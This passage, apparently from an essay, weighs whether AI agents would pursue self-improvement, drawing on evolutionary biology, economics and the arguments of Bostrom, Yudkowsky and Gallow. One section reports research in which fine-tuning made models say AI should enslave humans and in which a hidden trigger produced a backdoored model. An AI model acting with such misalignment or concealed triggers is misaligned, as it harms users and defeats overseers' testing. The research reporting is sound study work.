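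It is unclear how often natural environments change in this way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can also evolve in an unchanging environment if connections reduce fitness. They evolved small networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input both contained certain patterns. In half of the runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured shorter connections, but less strongly than correct answers.

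After 25,000 generations, the networks with connection costs scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, and the others scored 0.18. The networks had separate parts for the left and right halves in 56 per cent of the runs with connection costs and in none of the runs without them. The researchers then changed the task for networks that had mastered it, so that a pattern on either side was enough. Networks with connection costs typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the researchers gave the two tasks in the opposite order, the figures were 12 and 222.5 generations.

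Short connections gave networks in the experiment an immediate advantage and happened to make later changes easier, though nothing rewarded networks for being easy to modify. Connections in real brains also use energy and space, which is a disadvantage for larger brains but may also have made brains more modular and easier to improve. However, the task in the experiment divides neatly into two halves, and Clune and colleagues found less modularity with a task that doesn't divide.

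Gene duplication can also separate functions. If one gene has two functions, a mutation that improves one may damage the other. If the gene is accidentally duplicated, each copy can specialise. Zhang describes a case in leaf-eating monkeys involving an enzyme that breaks down two forms of RNA. Breaking down one form mainly helps to digest food, and breaking down the other probably helps to defend against viruses. After the gene duplicated, one copy acquired nine changes, some of which made it better at digestion in the monkey's acidic small intestine. Each change weakened its activity against the other form of RNA, so selection would have removed them if the other copy hadn't kept that activity.

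But genes also gain new functions. Martin and Tate (2024) report in *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes* that older genes are more pleiotropic, so duplication does not seem to separate functions as fast as genes gain them.

Natural selection may not improve even a well-separated module. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* (2020) describes an experiment on bacteria whose protein-building machinery had defects of different severity. Populations that began with severe defects acquired mutations in this machinery, but those that began with milder defects acquired none. If mutations elsewhere in the genome bring larger gains, they can spread through the population first, and the module stops improving. A programmer can choose to work on the neglected module, though the larger gains elsewhere may be a good reason not to.

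All this weakens pleiotropy as an explanation for why great intelligence is rare. Selection enlarged guppy brains relative to their bodies in two generations, so brain size is at least partly separable from body size. Pleiotropy probably makes some improvements slower and more harmful, but there is little evidence that it rules out large ones.

### Upgrading a software agent

A typical AI agent today consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output, and developers set them by training the model on examples. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, controls what text the model receives, how many times it runs and which tools it can use. Developers can upgrade any of these parts:

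| Upgrade | How to test it | How to undo it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing time | Run the same tasks with more and less time | Lower the limit | Some answers get worse |
| Tools and external memory | Run the tasks with and without them | Disconnect the tool or delete the notes | Actions already taken have lasting effects |
| Changed scaffolding | Compare the old and new versions on the same tasks | Restore the old code | The new version fails on tasks outside the test |
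| Changed weights | Test the new ability and as many old ones as possible | Restore the saved weights | Behaviour changes in ways that nobody thought to test |

A calculator is an almost perfectly separable upgrade. It gives the model correct arithmetic without changing anything the model has learned, and if the calculator breaks, the model can work as it did before.

Extra computing time is almost as easy to add and remove, but it sometimes makes performance worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details, on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

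An error in an agent's external memory can have effects that remain after it is corrected. If an agent stores a wrong price in its notes and uses it in a hundred orders before anyone notices, deleting the note prevents further mistakes but doesn't cancel the orders. Similarly, restoring an agent's earlier scaffolding doesn't undo what the agent did while using the changed version. Scaffolding is still easy to compare and restore because it is ordinary code, which is a large part of what makes it practical for coding agents to rewrite their own.

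### Side effects of changing the weights

Changing the weights is the upgrade that most resembles a mutation, because the same weights contribute to many different abilities. But training uses examples to calculate a direction that should improve the model's answers to those examples. Mutations go in random directions, and in Fisher's model this makes them less likely to help as the number of traits grows. A step of length 0.1z aimed straight at the optimum would bring the organism 0.1z closer, whether it has 25 traits or 2,500.

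But the calculation reflects only what the examples measure. If a developer trains a model only on legal questions, the calculation does nothing to preserve the model's ability to write poetry. AI researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

How much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers according to how well they score. Both methods could reach similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting depended closely on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task from those it originally tended to give.

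*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 follow-up by Shenfeld and colleagues, used a copy of a model that could see a worked example to train a copy that could not. This caused much less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a single model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones. Forgetting therefore seems to come partly from the training method, and developers can reduce it.

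Training can also add unwanted behaviour. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to them. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases with some models.

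The same kind of training did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. One plausible explanation is that the original examples fitted a general pattern of harmful behaviour that the model had already learned, and that training strengthened the whole pattern.

Even extensive testing can also miss such a change if the developer doesn't know what triggers it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise.

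Developers sometimes store a weight change as a small separate file, called an adapter, which they can easily attach to a model or remove. Storing a change this way doesn't keep its effects narrow. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment by training a single very small adapter on bad medical advice.

A bad weight change may be fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model's behaviour. Restoring the saved weights is more reliable because it reverses every change, including undetected ones.

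### Differences of kind and of degree

The most distinctive advantage of software is that an individual agent can return to an earlier state. A population of birds has a backup of sorts, because most birds still carry the old version of a gene while a new mutation is rare. But an individual bird with a harmful mutation can't go back to the old version.

Deliberate self-improvement also differs from natural selection almost in kind, because an agent improving itself can use other materials and choose which part to improve. No series of mutations would attach a calculator to a bird's brain, and selection can't be directed away from an easy gain toward a neglected module.

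Upgrades vary in how many side effects they have, and software upgrades do not always have fewer than biological ones. A mutation that changes one gene's activity in one tissue may have fewer side effects than a round of fine-tuning that alters a model's answers to unrelated questions. Giving an agent a calculator has fewer side effects than either, but it also adds less ability. An agent will gain little from a calculator if it can't tell which calculation it needs to do, or from a search engine if it misunderstands the results.

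An agent's reason to improve itself therefore depends partly on what its weaknesses are. If it mainly lacks information, time or the ability to calculate exactly, it can make separable improvements and check each one. If its judgement is poor, it may need new weights, and would then face a problem similar to the one pleiotropy causes for animals.

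## The reply that both processes weigh marginal costs against marginal benefits

Someone who finds the objection from evolution persuasive can accept that a planning agent looks further ahead than selection does, faces different kinds of costs and can sometimes undo its mistakes. But the agent still has to give something up to improve itself. If it spends hours of computing on self-improvement, it has fewer left for its task, and if it buys chips, it has less money for sensors. Foresight helps it estimate these opportunity costs, meaning the value of the best alternatives it gives up, but doesn't remove them.

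Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing time to sort as many records as it can. It starts at 10 records an hour, and each hour spent improving its method raises its speed by 1 record an hour. If it never improves, it sorts 1,000 records. Its best plan is to spend 45 hours improving and then sort 55 records an hour for the remaining 55 hours, which gives 3,025. A 46th hour of improvement would gain 54 records, one for each hour left, but lose the 55 that the agent could have sorted in that hour.

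The agent should therefore keep improving itself until the marginal benefit no longer exceeds the marginal cost. Natural selection applies the same rule to the seed-hiding birds, since a better memory that adds 0.10 offspring but takes away 0.15 dies out. On this reply, it doesn't matter that only the agent plans. If more intelligence seldom brings an animal a net benefit, an agent that calculated correctly would often reach the same conclusion about itself.

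The reply is right that both processes weigh marginal costs against marginal benefits, but they will reach the same result only if those costs and benefits are also similar. The agent in the example doesn't stop improving itself until it is five and a half times as fast as when it started.

### Bostrom's concessions

Bostrom accepts most of this reasoning. He thinks an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence or knowledge of its own. An agent may also prefer less of both if they take time and effort to acquire or need a lot of storage or processing. It may have a final goal of staying ignorant about something, or get on better with other agents if they can see that it doesn't know.

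The point about experts depends partly on what counts as cognitive enhancement. If adding a tool counts, an agent that relies on an expert has arguably enhanced itself already, and it is turning down a further change to its own mind.

Bostrom also describes a flaw in reasoning that may not be worth fixing. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain has made a mistake, and a bookmaker can exploit it with a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. The bookmaker sells this person two tickets for 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Both tickets look fairly priced to the buyer, who spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. But an agent that expects never to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving its probabilities inconsistent, and it saves the effort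 of correcting them.

His biological example is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, because an animal that never moves again has less information to process. Adults still have a small cluster of nerve cells. Selection, without any planning by the animal, produced a policy that a planner with the same prospects might well have chosen, which counts in favour of the reply.

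The marginal rule applies even where Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. If an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, each improvement could affect how well it uses everything it later controls, so the marginal benefit may stay above the marginal cost for a very long time. This result depends on the agent's preferences. Bostrom notes that even an agent with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it discounted the future steeply enough.

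### Equal returns for animals and investors

Yudkowsky applies the rule to both investors and organisms. An investor who can move money freely should shift it from investment Y to investment X if X brings in more at the margin. As the money moves, the marginal return on X falls and that on Y rises, until the two are about equal. Yudkowsky argues that a species in rough evolutionary equilibrium will have reached a similar balance, in which one more unit of energy would add about as much to fitness in the brain as in the immune system. If it added much more in the immune system, selection would favour animals that moved energy there.

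This holds only as far as energy can move freely between organs. The finding that body fat can supply just 60 to 70 per cent of a brain's needs suggests that energy can't always move freely. The balance is also local. A population can have equal returns on every small change even though a much larger change, across a fitness valley, would make it better off.

Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if a mutation let the human brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. Selection might favour the smaller brain, as it would for the hunter who can already outwit a deer. Or a more efficient brain might be so much more worth having that selection would favour a larger one. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. People sometimes respond to cheaper lighting, for example, by using so much more of it that they spend more in total.

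A bottleneck can prevent this. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1, the second takes 2, and so on, so 54 units of work produce nine meals. A machine that makes all the buns saves 9 units, but the tenth hot dog would take 10, so there is still no tenth meal. Similarly, when an AI system improves one part of its reasoning, another part may then limit what it can do.

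### A model of how much to invest

A simple model shows when greater efficiency should lead to more investment. Let x be the amount of hardware that an agent buys, c the cost of each unit, and e the efficiency with which the agent uses it. The agent's capability is e × x. Suppose the value of that capability to the agent is

value = (e × x)^(1 − s) / (1 − s)

where s is a positive number that measures how quickly returns diminish. For every 1 per cent increase in x, the value of the next unit falls by about s per cent. (When s is exactly 1, the formula breaks down and the logarithm of e × x takes its place.) When s is above 1, the value is negative and rises towards zero without ever reaching it. This suits an agent that can at best avoid all its mistakes.

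The next unit of hardware is worth e^(1 − s) × x^(−s). The agent should stop buying when this equals c, which happens at

x = (e^(1 − s) / c)^(1/s)

If e and c both start at 1, the best investment is 1 whatever the value of s. Changes then have very different effects:

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment after efficiency doubles | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Capability after efficiency doubles | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
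| Investment after unit cost falls to a tenth | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Total spending after unit cost falls to a tenth | 10 | 1 | 0.32 |

The Jevons paradox appears when s is below 1. If s is 0.5, an agent that becomes twice as efficient should buy twice as much hardware, and one whose hardware falls to a tenth of the price should spend ten times as much on it. If s is 2, an agent that becomes more efficient should buy less. For a brain that uses 20 units of energy, the improvement in Yudkowsky's example would raise the best investment to about 21.1 units if s is 0.5 and lower it to about 19.5 if s is 2. As s increases, the best investment approaches 19 units, which would be right for a hunter who gains nothing from further thought.

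An agent that buys less hardware hasn't necessarily chosen to be less intelligent. When s is 2, it cuts its investment by 29 per cent but becomes 41 per cent more capable because it has a better method. That method is itself a cognitive enhancement, and the agent has reason to want it at every value of s, as long as finding it doesn't take too many resources. The drawbacks of large brains are therefore a better guide to whether an agent should buy more hardware than to whether it should look for better ways to use the hardware it has.

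An animal and an AI system can differ in all three quantities. For the animal, c depends on how many offspring it loses by feeding a gram of brain. For the AI system, c depends on the price of chips and electricity and on what else the system could do with the money. The exponent s depends on the task, and an agent that only has to keep one room at 20 degrees presumably has a high s. If each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power, as the pessimistic view holds, and equal gains are equally valuable, then s is 1. Even then, a tenfold fall in cost makes it worth buying ten times as much computing power.

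The smooth curve leaves out upgrades that are useless until they are complete. The agent has to compare the total benefits of such an upgrade with its total costs, as in the earlier example of an upgrade paid for in three instalments.

### Why hominin brains grew

Human evolution is the best-known case in which brains came to use more energy rather than less. Yudkowsky attributes most of the human advantage to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information with the same amount of tissue. He argues that strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. The guppies whose brain sizes diverged by 9 per cent in two generations support the claim that organ size can change quickly.

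If further thinking had brought little benefit as algorithms improved, hominin brains should have shrunk. They grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms raised the return on additional brain tissue. Additional tissue can also raise the return on better algorithms, because there is more tissue to run them on. He compares this to paying $1 million for an innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1 per cent better, which is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

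Yudkowsky says human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', which is a little high. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of just under 400 cubic centimetres and a modern human's about 1,350, so ours is about three and a half times as large. It is about three times as large as the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early hominin that lived more than 3 million years ago and had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) likewise describes australopith brains as slightly larger than those of chimpanzees and puts the growth since then at a factor of three. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) traces the growth to increases within individual species. Yudkowsky's inference requires only that the increase was substantial,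 so the correction doesn't affect it.

A more serious problem is that factors other than efficiency can also make a brain grow. In the model above, the best investment triples if s is 0.5 and efficiency triples, if s is 0.8 and efficiency rises 81-fold, or if s is 2, efficiency stays the same and the unit cost falls to a ninth. Human ancestors may well have found it easier to feed a large brain once they had richer food. We can't tell from growth in brain size alone which of these things happened.

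*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a much more detailed model and reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Yudkowsky's. The model simulates a population of females whose genes control how much energy goes at each age into the brain, into mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and into the rest of the body. The brain acquires and stores skills that help the animal get energy. An individual may face the environment alone, work with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner in competing with another pair. González-Forero used measurements of the energy needed to maintain brain tissue, so the model predicts brain sizes in kilograms.

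The model can reproduce the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species when the only changes are to the mix of these challenges, how quickly the returns from learning diminish, and how partners' skills combine, though earlier work with it matched *Australopithecus afarensis* less well than the others. González-Forero got from an australopith-sized brain to a modern human one by sharply increasing the share of challenges that individuals face alone, reducing the share they face with a partner, and making the returns from learning diminish more slowly. Slowly diminishing returns might come from culture, since a skilled individual can keep learning from what others already know.

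In this model, cooperation disfavors large brains because an individual can rely on its partner's brain instead of growing a large one itself. This closely resembles Bostrom's point about expert advice. Competition between individuals can start an arms race in brain size, but the energy required prevents it from settling at human-sized brains and bodies.

In the model, brains triple in size with no direct selection for brain size. An animal with a larger brain but the same number of follicles would have the same fitness. Brains grow because genes that lead to more follicles late in development also lead to larger brains. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain's size as a possible by-product of selection for fertility.

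The model shows no direct selection largely because of how it defines fitness. It assumes that every individual has the same chance of survival at every age and that fertility depends only on follicles, so a clever animal can't gain offspring by escaping predators. But skills still bring in energy for growth, so a larger brain can increase fitness indirectly. Yudkowsky's argument covers all of a larger brain's effects on fitness, including indirect ones, so it conflicts with the model less than the word "by-product" suggests.

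The model does cast doubt on his explanation for the growth. Once skills level off in adulthood, each gram of brain supports the same amount of skill throughout, and González-Forero got human-sized brains without making the tissue more efficient. Better algorithms probably evolved, but a change in what there was to learn could also have raised the return on brain tissue.

This is still only one model. It leaves out sex, and under some starting conditions brain size collapses instead of reaching human size. According to a summary by KLI, the Austrian institute where González-Forero works, the researchers caution that confirming the by-product account would at least require comparing it with models that include selection for cognition.

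### How an agent can apply the rule to itself

*Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by the artificial intelligence researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, gives a general formula for how an agent might decide whether further thought is worthwhile. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. The paper treats each computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent goes on to do, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it.

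Suppose an agent thinks option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 9. If it thinks about B for longer, it expects a 20 per cent chance that its estimate of B will rise to 14 and an 80 per cent chance that it will fall to 7.75. The agent will choose B if the estimate rises and A otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8. The extra thought is therefore worth 0.8, and the agent should go ahead if the delay reduces its payoff by less than that. If A were worth 15, the extra thought would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A either way.

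Working out the value of every possible computation would itself take a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald used shortcuts. One is to judge a computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards, so an agent that can plan doesn't always do so when it decides what to think about. This can go wrong when two computations would change the decision only if the agent did both. The agent will then do neither, just as selection tends to remove a mutation that helps only in combination with another.

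An agent can reuse a lasting improvement, unlike a single computation. An upgrade that requires giving up 20 units of value and adds 0.8 units to each decision is a waste for one decision, but well worth making if the agent will face a thousand similar ones.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied similar reasoning to self-improvement in 2003, when he proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program makes a change only when it has proved, from a formal description of its goal, hardware and environment, that making the change now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. The proof has to include the opportunity cost of making the change now, because further searching might find a better one.

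A Gödel machine has no built-in preference for becoming more intelligent. If its goal and circumstances make every available upgrade not worthwhile, and its formal description is accurate, it will never find a proof that an upgrade is worthwhile and will leave its code unchanged. It may also miss worthwhile upgrades, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A more ordinary difficulty is that in a complicated environment there is usually only evidence that an upgrade would help, and proving it would require a much more complete description of the environment than anyone has.

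Economists have studied the same choice in people. Yoram Ben-Porath's *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967) models someone who divides time between earning and learning. A skill pays off only while the person is still working, so its value falls as retirement approaches, and it becomes worth spending less time on learning. This is one reason people do most of their formal education when they are young.

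The investment model can show how strong this effect is. Suppose an upgrade brings a steady benefit for as long as the agent's task lasts, the agent discounts future benefits at 5 per cent a year, and it pays for the upgrade at the start. The table gives the best investment as a percentage of what it would be for a 40-year task:

| Years left | Present value of a benefit of 1 a year | Best investment if s = 0.5 | Best investment if s = 2 |
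|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1% | 33% |

A short horizon reduces investment most when returns diminish slowly, because a long horizon would then have justified a very large investment. In the record-sorting example, an agent with only 10 hours should spend none of them on improvement.

Ben-Porath's model also accounts for the higher wages that more skilled people give up when they study, an effect that forecasts of rapid self-improvement can easily miss. More skilled people learn faster too, and Ben-Porath assumes that these effects cancel out. A more capable AI system may likewise find its next improvement more quickly, but it will give up more of what it could otherwise achieve in each hour it spends looking.

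### Whether arbitrary goals favour enhancement

The discussion so far takes the agent's goal as given. But Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals, and two philosophers doubt that we can say much about what an agent would do if we know nothing about its goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. To predict whether an agent will seek cognitive enhancement, we need to know what it would give up and what else it could do. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its mind first.

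Gallow then tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He gives every possible history of the world a random score for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Each history has the same expected score, and the scores are independent of one another. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer any option A to any option B as to prefer B to A, even when A is a plan to become more intelligent.

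Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices. She is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes gets the average of their scores, which tends to be middling, while an option with one certain outcome may score very high or very low. The best of several options is therefore more likely to be a fairly certain one. In an example with three options, the chances of her choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the bias can be quite small. In many simple decisions, she is also more likely than not to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and she tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later.

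None of these is a bias towards cognitive enhancement as such. Gallow thinks the preference for certainty may count against enhancement, because Sia can't easily predict what she would decide if she were more intelligent.

However, the preference for further choices might count in its favour. Suppose Sia can refuse an upgrade, which leaves her with one plan, or accept it, which gives her a choice of four. If all five plans have equally uncertain results, each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the best of the five begins with the upgrade. When Gallow posted a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* on a discussion forum, a reader objected that most randomly chosen goals would lead Sia to gain technology and resources early on and use them later. Gallow replied that plans to gain power have an advantage because there are more of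 them and a disadvantage because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which would matter more in the reader's example. The reader then argued, in line with the five-plan example, that we can't work out how likely Sia is to start with an improvement by comparing one complete plan with another.

The reader also imagined a case in which better technology gives Sia no additional options but makes each of her actions change the world ten times as much. Whether she should want it depends on how we draw her desires. If the score of each history is independent of all the others, as Gallow assumes, reaching more distant histories is no advantage, because a history very like the present one is just as likely to be her favourite. If similar histories have similar scores, small changes can make only small improvements, so the power to make larger changes is worth having. Another commenter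 thought the second assumption much more realistic, and it surely is for most goals that people have or would try to give a machine. Gallow's result is therefore good evidence that instrumental rationality alone doesn't favour enhancement, but weaker evidence about agents with the goals they are likely to have.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* begins by arguing that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with a particular alternative. Suppose a job applicant will get the job by writing to either the head of the department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees that he gets the job, but makes success no more likely than not writing to the head. It promotes his goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean.

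Sharadin uses this to criticise the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Extreme amounts would help with almost any goal compared with having no resources, but often not compared with having moderate amounts. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. He says the argument also applies to power and influence, and it seems to extend to cognitive enhancement, which he doesn't discuss. A more intelligent agent may be better placed than one that can barely reason, but that gives a fairly capable agent no reason to prefer a cognitive upgrade over a new sensor.

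Opportunity cost also suggests a limit to the reply that both processes obey the same rule. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected value. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so an agent's costs depend on its desires. An animal always has other uses for its energy, but an agent whose single goal is almost certainly complete may have no other use for its resources. Under the marginal rule, it then has no reason to stop while another check, or a better way of checking, would make success even slightly more likely.

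## How much the evolutionary record should change our minds

An agent that plans may face very different trade-offs from an animal, but the rarity of large brains could still be evidence about whether the agent should enhance itself. One measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis.

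### Putting numbers on the objection

Hypothesis A is that cognitive enhancement is useful to most planning agents in most situations. Hypothesis B is that it isn't. We observe that large brains are rare.

How well the observation fits A depends on why brains stayed small. Some possible reasons, such as fitness valleys or a narrow birth canal, limit natural selection but wouldn't limit a planning agent. If these limits would have kept most brains small even if greater intelligence would benefit a planner overall, we should expect large brains to be rare under either hypothesis, so let the probability of rarity be 0.9 under both. If the limits weren't that strong, we should still expect rarity under B (0.9 again), but it is surprising under A, because something that benefits most planners overall should often have benefited animals too. Let the probability of rarity under A in this case be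 0.3.

If there is an 80 per cent chance that the limits bind, the probability of the observation under A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The likelihood ratio in favour of B is 0.9 / 0.78, or about 1.15, and someone who began with even odds on A should now give it 46 per cent. Other chances give other results:

| Chance that the limits bind | Probability of rarity under A | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of A, starting from 50% |
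|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 1.15 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.42 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 0% | 0.30 | 3 | 25% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them, but some matter more than others. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the limits bind, the ratio can't rise above 1.25 even if we replace the 0.3 with zero. So people who agree that the limits probably bind may reach similar conclusions even if they disagree about how surprising rarity would be without the limits.

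If the limits bind in all lineages or in none, ten small-brained lineages together give a ratio of almost exactly 1.25. Each lineage is a separate piece of evidence only if the limits might bind in one lineage and not in the next. In that case, ten of them would give a ratio of 1.15 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 4.2.

The freely rotating wheel is a clear example of a useful design that evolution has trouble producing. Yudkowsky points out that wheels are highly efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, including in the molecule that makes most of a cell's fuel. A half-evolved wheel is seldom useful, and an organ that has to grow from tissue can't easily spin freely. The rarity of wheels in animals is therefore no reason for engineers to avoid them.

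Brains are a less clear case. Guppies already carried the variants for slightly larger brains, so no fitness valley stood in the way. But guppies with larger brains have fewer offspring, and an AI system might not have a similar loss. Other drawbacks may or may not apply to AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that intelligence is less valuable in a very dangerous environment, because an animal that will probably die soon has little time to benefit from learning better. An AI agent shares this problem only if its horizon is short. So a figure near 80 per cent may suit an agent with plentiful computing, a long horizon and separable upgrades, while one nearer 20 per cent may suit an agent whose circumstances are more like an animal's.

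### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to be careful with patterns like this one. Yudkowsky uses this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in the debate about how quickly AI systems might improve themselves.

Lucas was writing about the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation to continue, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effects of a new policy should model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources.

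Yudkowsky made a similar point in response to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to a time when machines would have a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on how fast human engineers worked, so it should speed up once the engineers were running on computers. In a naive calculation, computing speed doubles in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this forecast, but he does think the old rate would no longer apply.

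Lucas's critique applies to the rarity of large brains, though Yudkowsky doesn't use it that way. We have observed that rarity under natural selection, and it may not persist when planning replaces selection. Following Lucas, we should look for whatever would stay the same. If each further gain on some kind of problem takes much more computation than the last, that probably holds for both brains and computers, whereas the number of chicks a bird loses by feeding its brain in spring won't carry over.

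The critique doesn't show which way a pattern will shift. In Lucas's own example, the change of policy led to high inflation and high unemployment at once, which was worse than the old curve predicted. For brains, the critique is a reason to think that the limits on selection may bind, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. It can't move the ratio below 1, so it isn't evidence that planners would gain from enhancement.

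### Hanson's case for tested regularities

The economist Robin Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks new mechanisms and abstractions are far too easy to invent. We can find out whether they are any good only by testing them on subjects we know well, so a distant and unfamiliar subject is the worst place to try new ones. He preferred concepts from economic growth research because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

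Some psychological research supports this kind of caution. People who estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be much too optimistic, and they become less accurate when they imagine in detail where and how they will do it. They do better if they recall when they finished last year. Psychologists call an estimate based on similar past cases the outside view.

Hanson also used the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better tools, including tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large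 community of builders and users. Engelbart's case is more direct evidence of the value of enhancement to a planner than any animal's brain is, because Engelbart was planning. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to compare a mouse with an AI system that redesigns itself. He argued that Engelbart didn't take over the world partly because his team's output fed back into its own abilities too slowly.

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view mainly because everyone who takes it chooses a different set of past cases. Kurzweil compared the arrival of very intelligent machines to Moore's Law, and Hanson compared it to farming and industry. An online commenter compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky thinks the method works for predictions about Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's. It should work less well when a new case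 differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. But he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many ways.

The objection from evolution has the same difficulty. If we class an AI system with optimising processes in general, most of the cases come from natural selection, which has usually produced modest brains. If we class it with agents that plan, the cases are mostly people, who spend years at school and build computers. Hanson wasn't arguing about the rarity of large brains, and his standard doesn't obviously help the objection. The objection assumes that selection and planning are similar enough to both favour modest intelligence. That assumption is itself an abstraction, and nobody has tested it by checking whether planners usually turn down the improvements that selection would have removed.

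An example from Yudkowsky suggests how to choose between the classes. We might predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because other people have died of it, or because a chemical in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles. The first prediction works because Socrates has the same kind of nerves and muscles as everyone else. Similarly, what happened to animals is a good guide to an AI system to the extent that the same causes are at work. An agent that is short of power and gains little from further thought may well end up with modest intelligence for much the same reasons as a bat.

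### The same discount for the human brain

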